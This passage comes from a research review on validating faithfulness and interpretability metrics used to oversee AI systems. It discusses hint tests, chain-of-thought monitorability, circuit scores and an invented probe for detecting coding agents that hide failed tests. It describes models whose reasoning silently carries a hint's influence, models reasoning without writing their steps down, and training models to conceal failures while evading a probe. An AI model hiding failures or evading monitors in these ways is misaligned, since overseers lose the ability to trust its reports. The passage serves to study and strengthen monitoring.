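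Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a more general objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The usual tests compare what a model writes before and after a change to its input. Because these tests don't examine the model's computation, Parcalabescu and Frank say the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could produce consistent answers and explanations even if it generated them by separate mechanisms.

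One study compared eight existing tests and a new one on 11 models. GPT-2's scores on questions about whether one sentence follows from another show how much the results depend on the test's design. It scored 0 per cent on early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes, and 100 per cent on paraphrasing and on a test that plants a suggested answer. The first three tests give a higher score when the model changes its answer, and the other two when it doesn't. GPT-2 got both extremes because it almost never changed its answer.

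The objection is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. When the reasoning comes first, altering it changes part of the model's input for the answer, much as patching changes an activation. This can show that the answer depends on the text, but not whether the model uses the text in the way the text describes.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and how much it contributes to the explanation. It then computes

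CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between the two sets of contributions

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure gives a score close to 1 when a model relies on the same words for its answer and its explanation. It doesn't require corrupting the model's reasoning, but estimating each word's contribution does involve hiding parts of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank consider the measure another test of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's internals.

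### Explanations for edited models

Chan and colleagues had tested attribution metrics by checking how often a metric scored a real explanation above a random one. Random words don't make a usable explanation in prose, so *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a method called Causal Diagnosticity, which edits facts stored in the model instead.

Suppose one copy of a model has been given the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another the false fact that London is. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" should then be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric applied to the first copy gets 1 point if it scores the Berlin explanation higher than the London one, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The metric's diagnosticity is its average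 over many such pairs, and random scoring would give 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this plan:

- In fact-checking, the question might be whether Rihanna is a singer, with one copy edited to treat her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer.
- In analogy, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". One copy can reason from capitals, while the other has had its capitals changed and can only reason that Paris is a city in France.
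- In object counting, an edit might turn a countertop into a fruit and a grape into furniture, so that the number of fruits in a list stays the same.
- In multi-hop reasoning, an edit changes one fact in a chain without changing the conclusion.

The table gives the results for metrics that apply to chain of thought, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
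|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

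The filler-token test did best overall and was the only metric significantly above 0.5 for both models on every task. These figures come from continuous versions of the corruption tests, which measure how far the score of the chosen answer falls, whereas the original yes-or-no versions record only whether the answer changes. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-token test scored 0.500 in its yes-or-no form and 0.828 in its continuous form. This is probably because removing either explanation usually leaves the answer at "No", which produces a tie in the yes-or-no form, while the continuous form can still detect which removal lowered the model's confidence more. Paraphrasing, however, did slightly better in its yes-or-no form on three of the four tasks.

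These results assume that the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared how predictable the two explanations were under the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. It was for nearly all pairs in fact-checking, but for fewer than half in analogy, perhaps because the models had learned the real capital cities too well. The analogy results are therefore weak evidence about the metrics. CC-SHAP could even be working correctly on Qwen, where it scored 0.318, if most of the pairs are labelled the wrong way round.

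Passing the check isn't conclusive either. In the main experiments, the edit was a sentence in the prompt, and the researchers had explanations written to match it. Such an explanation may be predictable to the model because it repeats the prompt, and a metric may score it higher for that reason, even if the model didn't reason from the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which edits the model's weights. The overall results were similar, which weakens this objection, but the weight edits worked much less well on fact-checking. When the edited models wrote their own explanations, those for analogy and counting often didn't reflect the edits at all.

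### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that doesn't touch the reasoning. They added a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and looked for cases where it changed the model's answer. If the reasoning didn't mention the bias, they counted it as unfaithful. The score is

(answers switched to the hint, with the hint mentioned) / (all answers switched to the hint)

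Causal Diagnosticity can't evaluate this test, because the model has to write new reasoning for the altered prompt.

The score depends heavily on the classifier used to decide whether a hint was mentioned. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from 12 models. The share rated faithful was 74.4 per cent with a search for set phrases, 82.6 per cent with the same search followed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude.

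The classifiers disagreed most about hints that appeal to someone's opinion, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The panel version rated 97.3 per cent of these cases faithful, while Claude rated 53.9 per cent. Young traces the gap to two definitions of faithfulness, one that requires only a mention of the hint and Claude's, which requires the model to acknowledge relying on it. A model might write that the professor favours A, say it will work the problem out for itself, and then argue for A. Only the first definition counts this as faithful. Since the hint did change the answer, Claude's stricter standard seems closer to faithfulness.

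Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time. Young's classifiers put the rate at 94.8 per cent using the panel and 74.8 per cent using Claude, although the prompts and the model version also differed. The rate also depends on which text is checked. In a keyword count in *Lie to Me* (2026), about 87.5 per cent of models' private reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to users.

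### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that hint tests treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of weights, so leaving something out doesn't make the rest false. They tested three small models, and the hint test labelled at least 80 per cent of the relevant cases unfaithful. The filler test classed more than 20 per cent of those same cases as faithful in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. The filler test measures whether the answer depends on the text, so a faithful result doesn't show that the text was accurate.

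Their next experiment sampled many chains of thought per question. If c of n samples that switch to the hinted answer mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model was using the hint all along and only sometimes wrote it down. But if 13 per cent of samples mention the hint, faithful@16 is already about 0.89. They reply that the curve stayed almost flat for other hints, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata, which random mentions wouldn't explain. A much lower rate of mentions would explain it, though: at 0.2 per cent, faithful@16 is only about 0.03. In any case, someone overseeing a model usually has the one chain of thought that led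 to the action, so k = 1 is the case that matters.

A third experiment gives stronger evidence that the text matters. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and reasoning c, and let x_h and c_h be the versions with the hint. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is the change in probability when the question omits the hint but the model is given the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. If the three probabilities are 0.10 for p(x, c), 0.35 for p(x_h, c) and 0.30 for p(x, c_h), the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.20. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in every model and task, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The reasoning therefore carried the hint's influence to the answer without revealing its source, which an auditor might find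 more worrying than reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31 per cent of the real ones. They repeated the filler test using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

A model's silence about a hint doesn't prove that its written steps are false. But the test includes only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so reasoning that omits the hint leaves out the most important fact about why the model chose that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found problems on ordinary questions without hints, where models didn't disclose systematic biases and used illogical shortcuts.

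*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, examined whether written reasoning is useful to a monitor. An earlier Anthropic experiment had used multiple-choice questions, which a model could answer correctly by guessing, without using the clue. To fix this, METR used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and clues that ranged from a stated answer to puzzles that a model had to work through. Among 21,272 runs with clues too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

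That result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, a model decodes the clue "7 + 8 * 2" step by step but writes that it saw the calculation in a dream. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the steps are visible, but unfaithful in the strict sense because the model misstates their source. The relaxed score therefore leaves out part of what faithfulness normally means, though it still measures whether the steps are visible, which a monitor can use.

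### From faithfulness to monitoring

METR also measured usefulness directly. A second model read each problem and chain of thought, without the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs with clues and 96.2 per cent of those without. Even for the easiest clues, which models often didn't mention, it caught about 99 per cent of the runs. However, the runs with clues used problems that the first model couldn't solve alone, while the others used problems it could sometimes solve. The detector may have done well partly by flagging problems that were too hard for the reasoning offered. Its false-alarm rate of 3.8 per cent would also be high for detecting rare behaviour.

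Other scores combine quantities that a monitor needs to keep apart. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* separates how often a model follows a cue from how often it conceals doing so. Suppose one model follows cues half the time and conceals this in 10 per cent of those cases, while another follows them 5 per cent of the time and always conceals it. Both conceal cue-following in 5 per cent of all cases, but a monitor would catch most of the first model's cue-following and none of the second's. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also examines cases in which the cue didn't change the answer, and treats failure to mention the cue as hidden unfaithfulness. But a faithful account could reasonably leave out a cue that played no part in the answer.

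Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic scores with human labels of which chains of thought were unfaithful. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric. A language model that judged the reasoning reached 0.782. On wrong answers, where 69 per cent of the labelled unfaithfulness occurred, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance.

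Unfaithfulness is associated with wrong answers in these labels but with accurate models in Bentham and colleagues' normalised score, so the two may be measuring different things. Human labels are also doubtful as ground truth for faithfulness, and annotators may be quicker to call reasoning unfaithful when it ends in an error. The language model could then score better because its judgements match the annotators' view of what good reasoning looks like.

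*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) sets faithfulness aside and defines an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. Monitorability is a measure of usefulness, and it depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a better monitor can catch more from the same text. It is also easier to check than faithfulness, because researchers can arrange or confirm the bad behaviour without knowing how the model computed it.

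Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute's earlier report, *Loss of Oversight*, anticipated a decline in the monitorability that comes from models needing to write their reasoning down. METR's most reassuring result, three failures in 21,272 runs, depends on that need. Those runs involved clues that 2025 models couldn't use without writing, and a more capable model might work out many of them silently.

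## Which errors recur, and which tests found them

The table gives one well-documented fault for each family of metrics, though most families have several.

| Metric | Introduced | Stated target | What the score tracked | Test that showed it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look of a saliency map | 2010s | Faithfulness | Edges in the image | Random weights | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 |
| Deletion scores for images | 2018 | Reliance on the deleted pixels | Damage to the image | Retraining on damaged images | Hooker and colleagues, 2018 |
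| Deletion scores for text | 2019 | Reliance on the deleted words | Handling of incomplete text | Raising the score on purpose | Hsia and colleagues, 2023 |
| Stability scores | 2018 | Quality of the explanation method | The model's robustness | Same method on a more robust model | Yeh and colleagues, 2019 |
| Probe accuracy | 2010s | What the network represents | What the probe can learn | Random labels | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 |
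| Accuracy of deception probes | 2025 | Deception | Lies told on instruction | Models trained to keep a secret | Cooney and colleagues, 2026 |
| Scores for neuron descriptions | 2023 | Accuracy of the description | Fit to the strongest examples | Corrupted labels | Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Explained variance of SAEs | 2023 | Recovery of the model's features | Reconstruction from other directions | Artificial data with known features | Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 |
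| Circuit faithfulness | 2022 | Share of behaviour a circuit explains | Details of ablation and averaging | Rescoring one circuit in several ways | Miller and colleagues, 2024 |
| IIA with learned maps | 2023 | Whether the network runs an algorithm | Power of the map | Random weights | Sutter and colleagues, 2025 |
| Answer changes without written reasoning | 2023 | Faithfulness of the reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Comparison with accuracy | Bentham and colleagues, 2024 |

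### Five causes

Errors in deletion tests and circuit scores have the same cause. Deletion tests replace part of the input and circuit scores replace part of the network's internals, and in both cases the replacement has an effect of its own. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect context distortion when it happens to a circuit. The remaining components receive altered inputs, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to those inputs, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour badly.

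Geng and colleagues measured the problem by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They counted how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score was the one that agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. For circuits from four automatic search methods, this happened in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Restoring some of the full model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors selected for this test. But distortion may not explain every error. The faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions, while the measure of agreement checks only the top answer, and this difference alone can make them rank circuits differently. The measure of agreement also relies on ablation, so distortion may affect it too.

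In other cases, the score inherits a property of the model. Stability scores follow its robustness, and scores for written reasoning follow its accuracy. Angdembay and colleagues examined a score that removes one step of the reasoning at a time:

(1/T) Σᵢ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except i)|

where T is the number of steps. A high value is supposed to mean that the reasoning is faithful, but reasoning that human annotators had called unfaithful tended to score higher. The AUROC was 0.349, where guessing would give 0.5. Among correct answers, faithful reasoning averaged 0.230 and reasoning made up to fit the answer averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve a problem finds the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation falls apart. The same reversal appeared in examples built with planted hints, where no annotator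 assigned the labels.

Researchers can also credit a network with results that a flexible fitting step produced. Nonlinear alignment maps and probes with hidden layers both have trained parts that can learn the task themselves. The extra network in C-SHAP-Eval similarly compensated for a completely random explanation.

Sometimes the data alone would produce the score, even with a very simple fitting step. Random layers preserve much of their input, which is why Heap and colleagues could find describable latents in networks that had learned nothing. This cause often combines with the previous one, because a fitting step can use only information that is in the data.

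Finally, the reference labels may reflect human expectations, as with localisation scores, or a different concept, as with instructed lies. Users may also misunderstand what the labels mean. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation of FaithCoT-Bench, the benchmark with the human annotations, had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have swapped the two groups on which the metrics behave most differently. The maintainers corrected the error in July 2026.

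### Four ways an inference can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies failures by where the inference goes wrong. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about a network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. The explanation's error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. Four things can go wrong:

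- Estimation error: the measured value of L(e) depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests.
- Misspecification: L(e) is high even for the best explanation of the permitted kind.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations share the lowest L(e).
- Mismatch between estimate and claim: L(e) isn't the quantity that the claim is about.

All five causes lead mainly to a mismatch, so the four modes are too coarse for choosing a repair. For example, retraining a network on damaged images may fix a deletion test but can't fix wrong labels. Estimation error corresponds to low reliability, as in the TPP scores that varied by 39 per cent between runs. Misspecification usually isn't a fault of the metric, because a high error correctly indicates a poor explanation. It can become a fault if a linear alignment map gives a low score for a variable that the network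 encodes nonlinearly, and a researcher concludes that the network lacks the variable.

The paper's demonstration on a randomised copy of BERT combines estimation error with mismatch. The researchers averaged the activations over each of the 300 film-review sentences. They then tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, correlated with the reviews' sentiment. As in the original salmon study, they deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests. In 120 tests with no real relationships, for example, about six would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to about 0.04 per cent. The researchers expect their weak correlations to disappear under such a correction.

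A probe's accuracy on the same random network stays above chance after the correction because it reflects real traces of the words. These traces might also let some of the correlations survive the correction in a much larger sample, since even a very weak correlation becomes significant with enough data. Taking either result as evidence that the network had learned to represent sentiment would be a mismatch between estimate and claim.

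### Is non-identifiability a validity failure?

In an example from the same paper, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output is always right whether we keep both units or keep only one and set the other to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule about simplicity can break it because the two units are interchangeable.

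One view is that the metric worked correctly. It measures whether a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, and all three circuits are. The tie comes from the network and the question being asked, so measuring the same quantity more precisely wouldn't remove it. A researcher makes the error by reporting one circuit as the mechanism instead of reporting that either pathway is enough.

The opposing view is that if three circuits all get perfect scores, a perfect score isn't valid evidence that the network uses one particular circuit and no other. Intervening on individual units is a better test. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with both units predicts this correctly, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The matching intervention on B rules out the circuit containing only A. A score that leaves out these interventions underrepresents the construct.

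The second view seems right when some feasible experiment would distinguish the candidate explanations. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, there is no difference for a metric to detect, and the first view is right. Large networks are harder to classify because redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

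### What each test can miss

Null controls are good at exposing scores that the data or a fitting step could produce without a trained network, but they can't reveal errors that depend on training. For example, testing an untrained network wouldn't have shown that reasoning scores follow accuracy, because an untrained network has almost no accuracy. Passing a null control is also weak evidence that a metric is valid, since Binder and colleagues showed that pure noise does best on one version of the randomisation test.

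Positive controls test whether a metric can pick out a known right answer, but a case built for the test may lack whatever causes errors elsewhere. On one of Geng and colleagues' artificial models, the faithfulness score never ranked an altered circuit above the known one. But when both circuits in a pair were altered, it ranked the worse one higher in 4.5 to 18.2 per cent of pairs, depending on the type of ablation. A metric that passes a positive control can therefore still rank wrong answers badly, which matters because researchers rarely have the right answer among their candidates.

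A constructed case may also differ from the real phenomenon it is meant to represent. Angdembay and colleagues built two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. They produced the first by instructing models to choose an answer and then justify it, and the second by planting hints that changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Probes trained on the first kind detected it in all seven models tested but couldn't recognise the reasoning that annotators had called unfaithful. Probes trained on the messier second kind sometimes could, depending on the model and the questions. Editing a model's knowledge, as Zaman and Srivastava did, carries a similar risk if the edit doesn't change how the model reasons.

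Metrics often disagree, and the disagreement is hard to interpret. Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness score as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They wrote eight existing scores in this form and found that the choices differed. On this account, disagreement between two scores suggests measurement error only if both are meant to use the same choices. Agreement proves little if the metrics share a fault, and even a clear conflict, such as the one between randomisation and deletion tests, may not show which metric is wrong.

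Deliberately inflating a score gives more direct evidence, because the score rises while the explanation stays the same, but somebody has to think of the right manipulation. Corruption tests for neuron descriptions instead make a description worse and check that its score falls. Neither approach would expose bad reference labels. For example, a localisation score falls when a map strays from the outlined object, so it passes a corruption test based on that outline even if the network relies on something else.

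If a metric fails to predict a practical outcome, people shouldn't use it for that purpose, but the failure doesn't show what the metric measures. Causal tracing might locate a fact correctly even if the location is a poor guide to where an edit will work. A metric can also predict an outcome without measuring the intended property. Answer correctness predicted human labels of unfaithful reasoning about as well as any purpose-built metric, but it doesn't measure unfaithfulness.

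### Scores offered as proof of a cause

A metric can measure something real without supporting the claim a paper bases on it. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined how often papers on networks' internal mechanisms use validation scores to support causal claims without stating the assumptions that connect the two. For example, a patching result supports a claim about a pathway only if the patch hasn't activated a dormant one.

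Lin and Liu began with ten papers. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from those assumptions, three partly separated the two, and two kept them separate. The last two were mainly about the weaknesses of interpretability methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover several methods rather than at random, and only one person classified them.

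Two people independently reviewed a second sample of 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. They counted 19 papers as using a score in place of stated assumptions when they settled disagreements by a strict rule, and 26 when they used a permissive one. The strict count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the lower figure for patching partly to published criticism of the method.

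These coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract has no room for a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 papers is very weak evidence about the full texts. The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the use of scores as causal support and 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions. Lin and Liu don't offer their counts as estimates for the whole field, but the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the practice occurs in well-known papers across several methods.

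### A selected sample of failures

Published failures are a selected sample, so we can't use the table to estimate what share of interpretability metrics are invalid. Researchers tend to test the metrics they already suspect, and editors and readers are probably more interested in a popular metric that fails than in one that works. We also can't use the table to judge which test is best at finding errors, since null controls may appear often partly because they are easy to run.

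Studies that test every metric of one type give a better idea of how often metrics fail. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for neuron descriptions, and 13 failed at least one of two checks, though that proportion depends on which scores they included.

A metric with a proven fault may still usually give the right answer. Geng and colleagues also made random edits to known circuits and kept every edited circuit, regardless of performance. When they ablated with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs on four language-model tasks, and in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on ten artificial ones. The rates on the four language-model tasks were higher for circuits found by automatic searches, so a metric's error rate on arbitrary candidates may understate its error rate on those that researchers actually compare.

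The table may also miss some failures, because it omits metrics that nobody has tested and a company that finds a fault in an internal metric may never publish it.

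## How to validate a metric before it certifies an oversight tool

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Monitors usually work from outside the model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement as one AI agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning. The institute warns in its technical primer that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

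Companies publish several kinds of evidence about monitoring. According to Lindsey, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with it) reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For tools that read activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer case studies from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, checked with other interpretability techniques and varied prompts. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 has an appendix on the basis for trusting the company's automated evaluation and monitoring tools. Case studies can show that a tool has found something real, but not how often it misses something or raises a false alarm.

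No formal certification for oversight tools appears to exist. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

Without a formal scheme, certifying a tool can only mean vouching for a specific claim about it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test claims about its monitors. Two of its six claims are that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's models and that they would detect an agent that went rogue inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give evaluators from several organisations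 about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Such evaluators will need scores to judge a monitor, and their verdict will be unreliable if those scores are unsound.

### Stating the claim and its rivals

Suppose that a company wants to use a probe to find transcripts in which a coding agent hides a failed test from its user. It scores the probe by balanced accuracy on 1,000 benchmark transcripts, and in half of these the agent hides a failure. The probe scores 0.84, where guessing would give 0.50. (All the numbers about this company are invented.)

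The company should first write down what it thinks the score measures and how it will use the probe. "The probe detects concealment" is too vague. It could mean that the probe picks out transcripts like those in the benchmark, or that it detects when the agent knows it is hiding something. Suppose the company makes the second, stronger claim and plans to use the probe to choose 100 transcripts a day for people to review.

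Defining a construct precisely can reveal that a benchmark's labels don't cover all of it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a latent property of a specific computation. A reasonable person who fully understood the computation would have to consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The computation must also influence the output, or plausibly be able to, but it need not be observable. A tool could therefore score perfectly on a benchmark that labels transcripts by visible misconduct and still miss misalignment that the transcripts don't show.

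Next, the company should list other ways for a probe to reach 0.84. The probe might respond to phrases that agents use when they claim success, to an instruction that told them to hide the failure, or to the length of the transcript. It might also have learned the task by itself from traces of the words. The company can test each explanation. If the probe relies on length, for example, its accuracy should fall when honest and dishonest transcripts are equally long.

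### The randomised-network test

To find out how much the probe can learn from traces of the words, the company can train it on randomised copies of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this null control into a significance test. Researchers make B random copies, apply the whole method to each, and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

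If the real network were no different from the copies, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the real one would come top with probability 1/(B + 1). Suppose the company makes 20 copies and the real network's score of 0.84 beats them all. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the random copies average 0.80. The probe scores 0.34 above guessing and only 0.04 above that average, so a network that has learned nothing gets about 88 per cent of the same gain.

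The p-value doesn't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. It would also be 0.048 if the copies averaged 0.51, so the company should report the size of the gain along with the p-value.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about a real network. *The Dead Salmons* trained sentiment probes on every layer of the language model BERT and of 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still hold part-of-speech information, as random layers do.

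A third experiment gave a more positive result. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial representations of the names accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The paper calls the trained layers' improvement slight, so the figure of 25 is probably high largely because the random copies varied so little.

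The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null, which takes little compute and is useful for claims about individual neurons. However, it can't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. For the company's claim, an important null is a probe on a different model that reads the same transcripts. If that also scores 0.84, the original probe may be detecting something in the text rather than the agent's knowledge.

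### Differences between single runs

The company also needs to know how much the score varies when it repeats the measurement. Chanin calculates a minimum reliable difference for comparing two tools that researchers have each scored once. They first score one tool five times with different random seeds and find the standard deviation s. Two single scores then differ reliably, at 95 per cent confidence, if the gap is at least

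2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The factor √2 accounts for variation in both scores, and 2.776 allows for having estimated s from only five runs. If the company's five runs give 0.83, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.85, then s is about 0.007 and the minimum reliable difference is about 0.028. A second probe that scores 0.86 in one run isn't reliably better than the first at 0.84. Averaging four runs of each probe would halve the minimum to 0.014, so a difference of 0.02 would be reliable.

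On the published sparse autoencoder that Chanin scored repeatedly, the minimum was 0.004 for the steadiest scores. For TPP at N = 50, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. The rule assumes that the two tools' scores are equally noisy, and it covers only the noise from scoring. Retraining a probe with a new seed may change its score by more than that noise does. The rule also applies only to a single comparison. Ten equally good probes form 45 pairs, and about two would seem to differ by chance.

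### Models trained to hide something

For a positive control, the company can train models to hide failed tests under a condition it chooses, such as when the user mentions a deadline. It then knows when to expect concealment without putting an instruction in the transcript. The condition should also occur in harmless tasks, or the probe could score well by detecting the deadline. Each model also needs a comparison model with the same extra training except for the concealment, because the probe might otherwise detect the training.

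Suppose the probe scores 0.81 and 0.79 on two such models, but 0.55 on a third that learned from examples, instead of a stated rule, to hide failures. The benchmark score of 0.84 then overstates how well the probe detects at least one kind of concealment. The company should narrow its claim or find out why the third model differs.

When the right answers are known, the company can also test the metric directly. A detector that is always right should get a perfect score, and the score should fall as the company replaces more of the detector's answers with coin flips. Balanced accuracy should drop from 1 to about 0.875 when a quarter of the answers are replaced. This metric is mathematically guaranteed to pass the test if the labels are right, but more complicated metrics can fail it. One score for sparse autoencoders ranked a perfect autoencoder below several trained ones.

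Researchers have tested tools on models with known hidden behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that models had acquired in later training. Both studies tested a whole investigation, which also depends on the investigator's skill, so they are better evidence that the tools are useful than that any single description is true.

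### Comparing two properties measured in two ways

The company should also check that the probe agrees with a different kind of measure of concealment, and that it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. A behavioural measure might be how often, when the company continues the same transcript many times, the agent works around the failed test, which suggests that it knew about the failure. The second property could be the agent's suspicion that it is being tested, because artificial transcripts might easily cause a probe to confuse the two. A behavioural measure of suspicion might be how much the agent's conduct changes when the company makes the scenario more realistic. These are the invented correlations:

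| | Concealment, probe | Concealment, behaviour | Suspicion, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment, behaviour | 0.35 | | |
| Suspicion, probe | 0.62 | 0.12 | |
| Suspicion, behaviour | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Campbell and Fiske's reasoning implies that two measures of concealment should correlate more strongly than two probes for different properties, but here the probes correlate at 0.62 and the concealment measures at only 0.35. Some of the 0.62 could reflect a real connection between the properties, since an agent that suspects a test may be more careful about what it hides. But the behavioural measures of the two properties correlate at only 0.20, so the probes probably both respond to something else, such as artificial-sounding text. The 0.35 may also be low because the behavioural measure of concealment is unreliable. The company should check how consistent that measure's results are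 before concluding that the probe is at fault.

### Trying to inflate the score

An outside team should then try to raise the score without improving the probe. Suppose the team finds that a list of twenty phrases, such as "all tests pass", scores 0.82 on the benchmark without using any activations. A high score would then be very weak evidence that a tool has access to the agent's knowledge.

The team could repair the benchmark by rewriting the agents' final messages so that honest and dishonest ones use the same phrases, then running the model on the new text. If the phrase list's score falls to 0.51 and the probe's only to 0.74, the revised benchmark is a better metric, even though the probe scores lower on it. The team should also train a model to hide failures while keeping the probe's output low, because a monitor that influences training may face the same pressure in practice.

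### New cases, real work and new models

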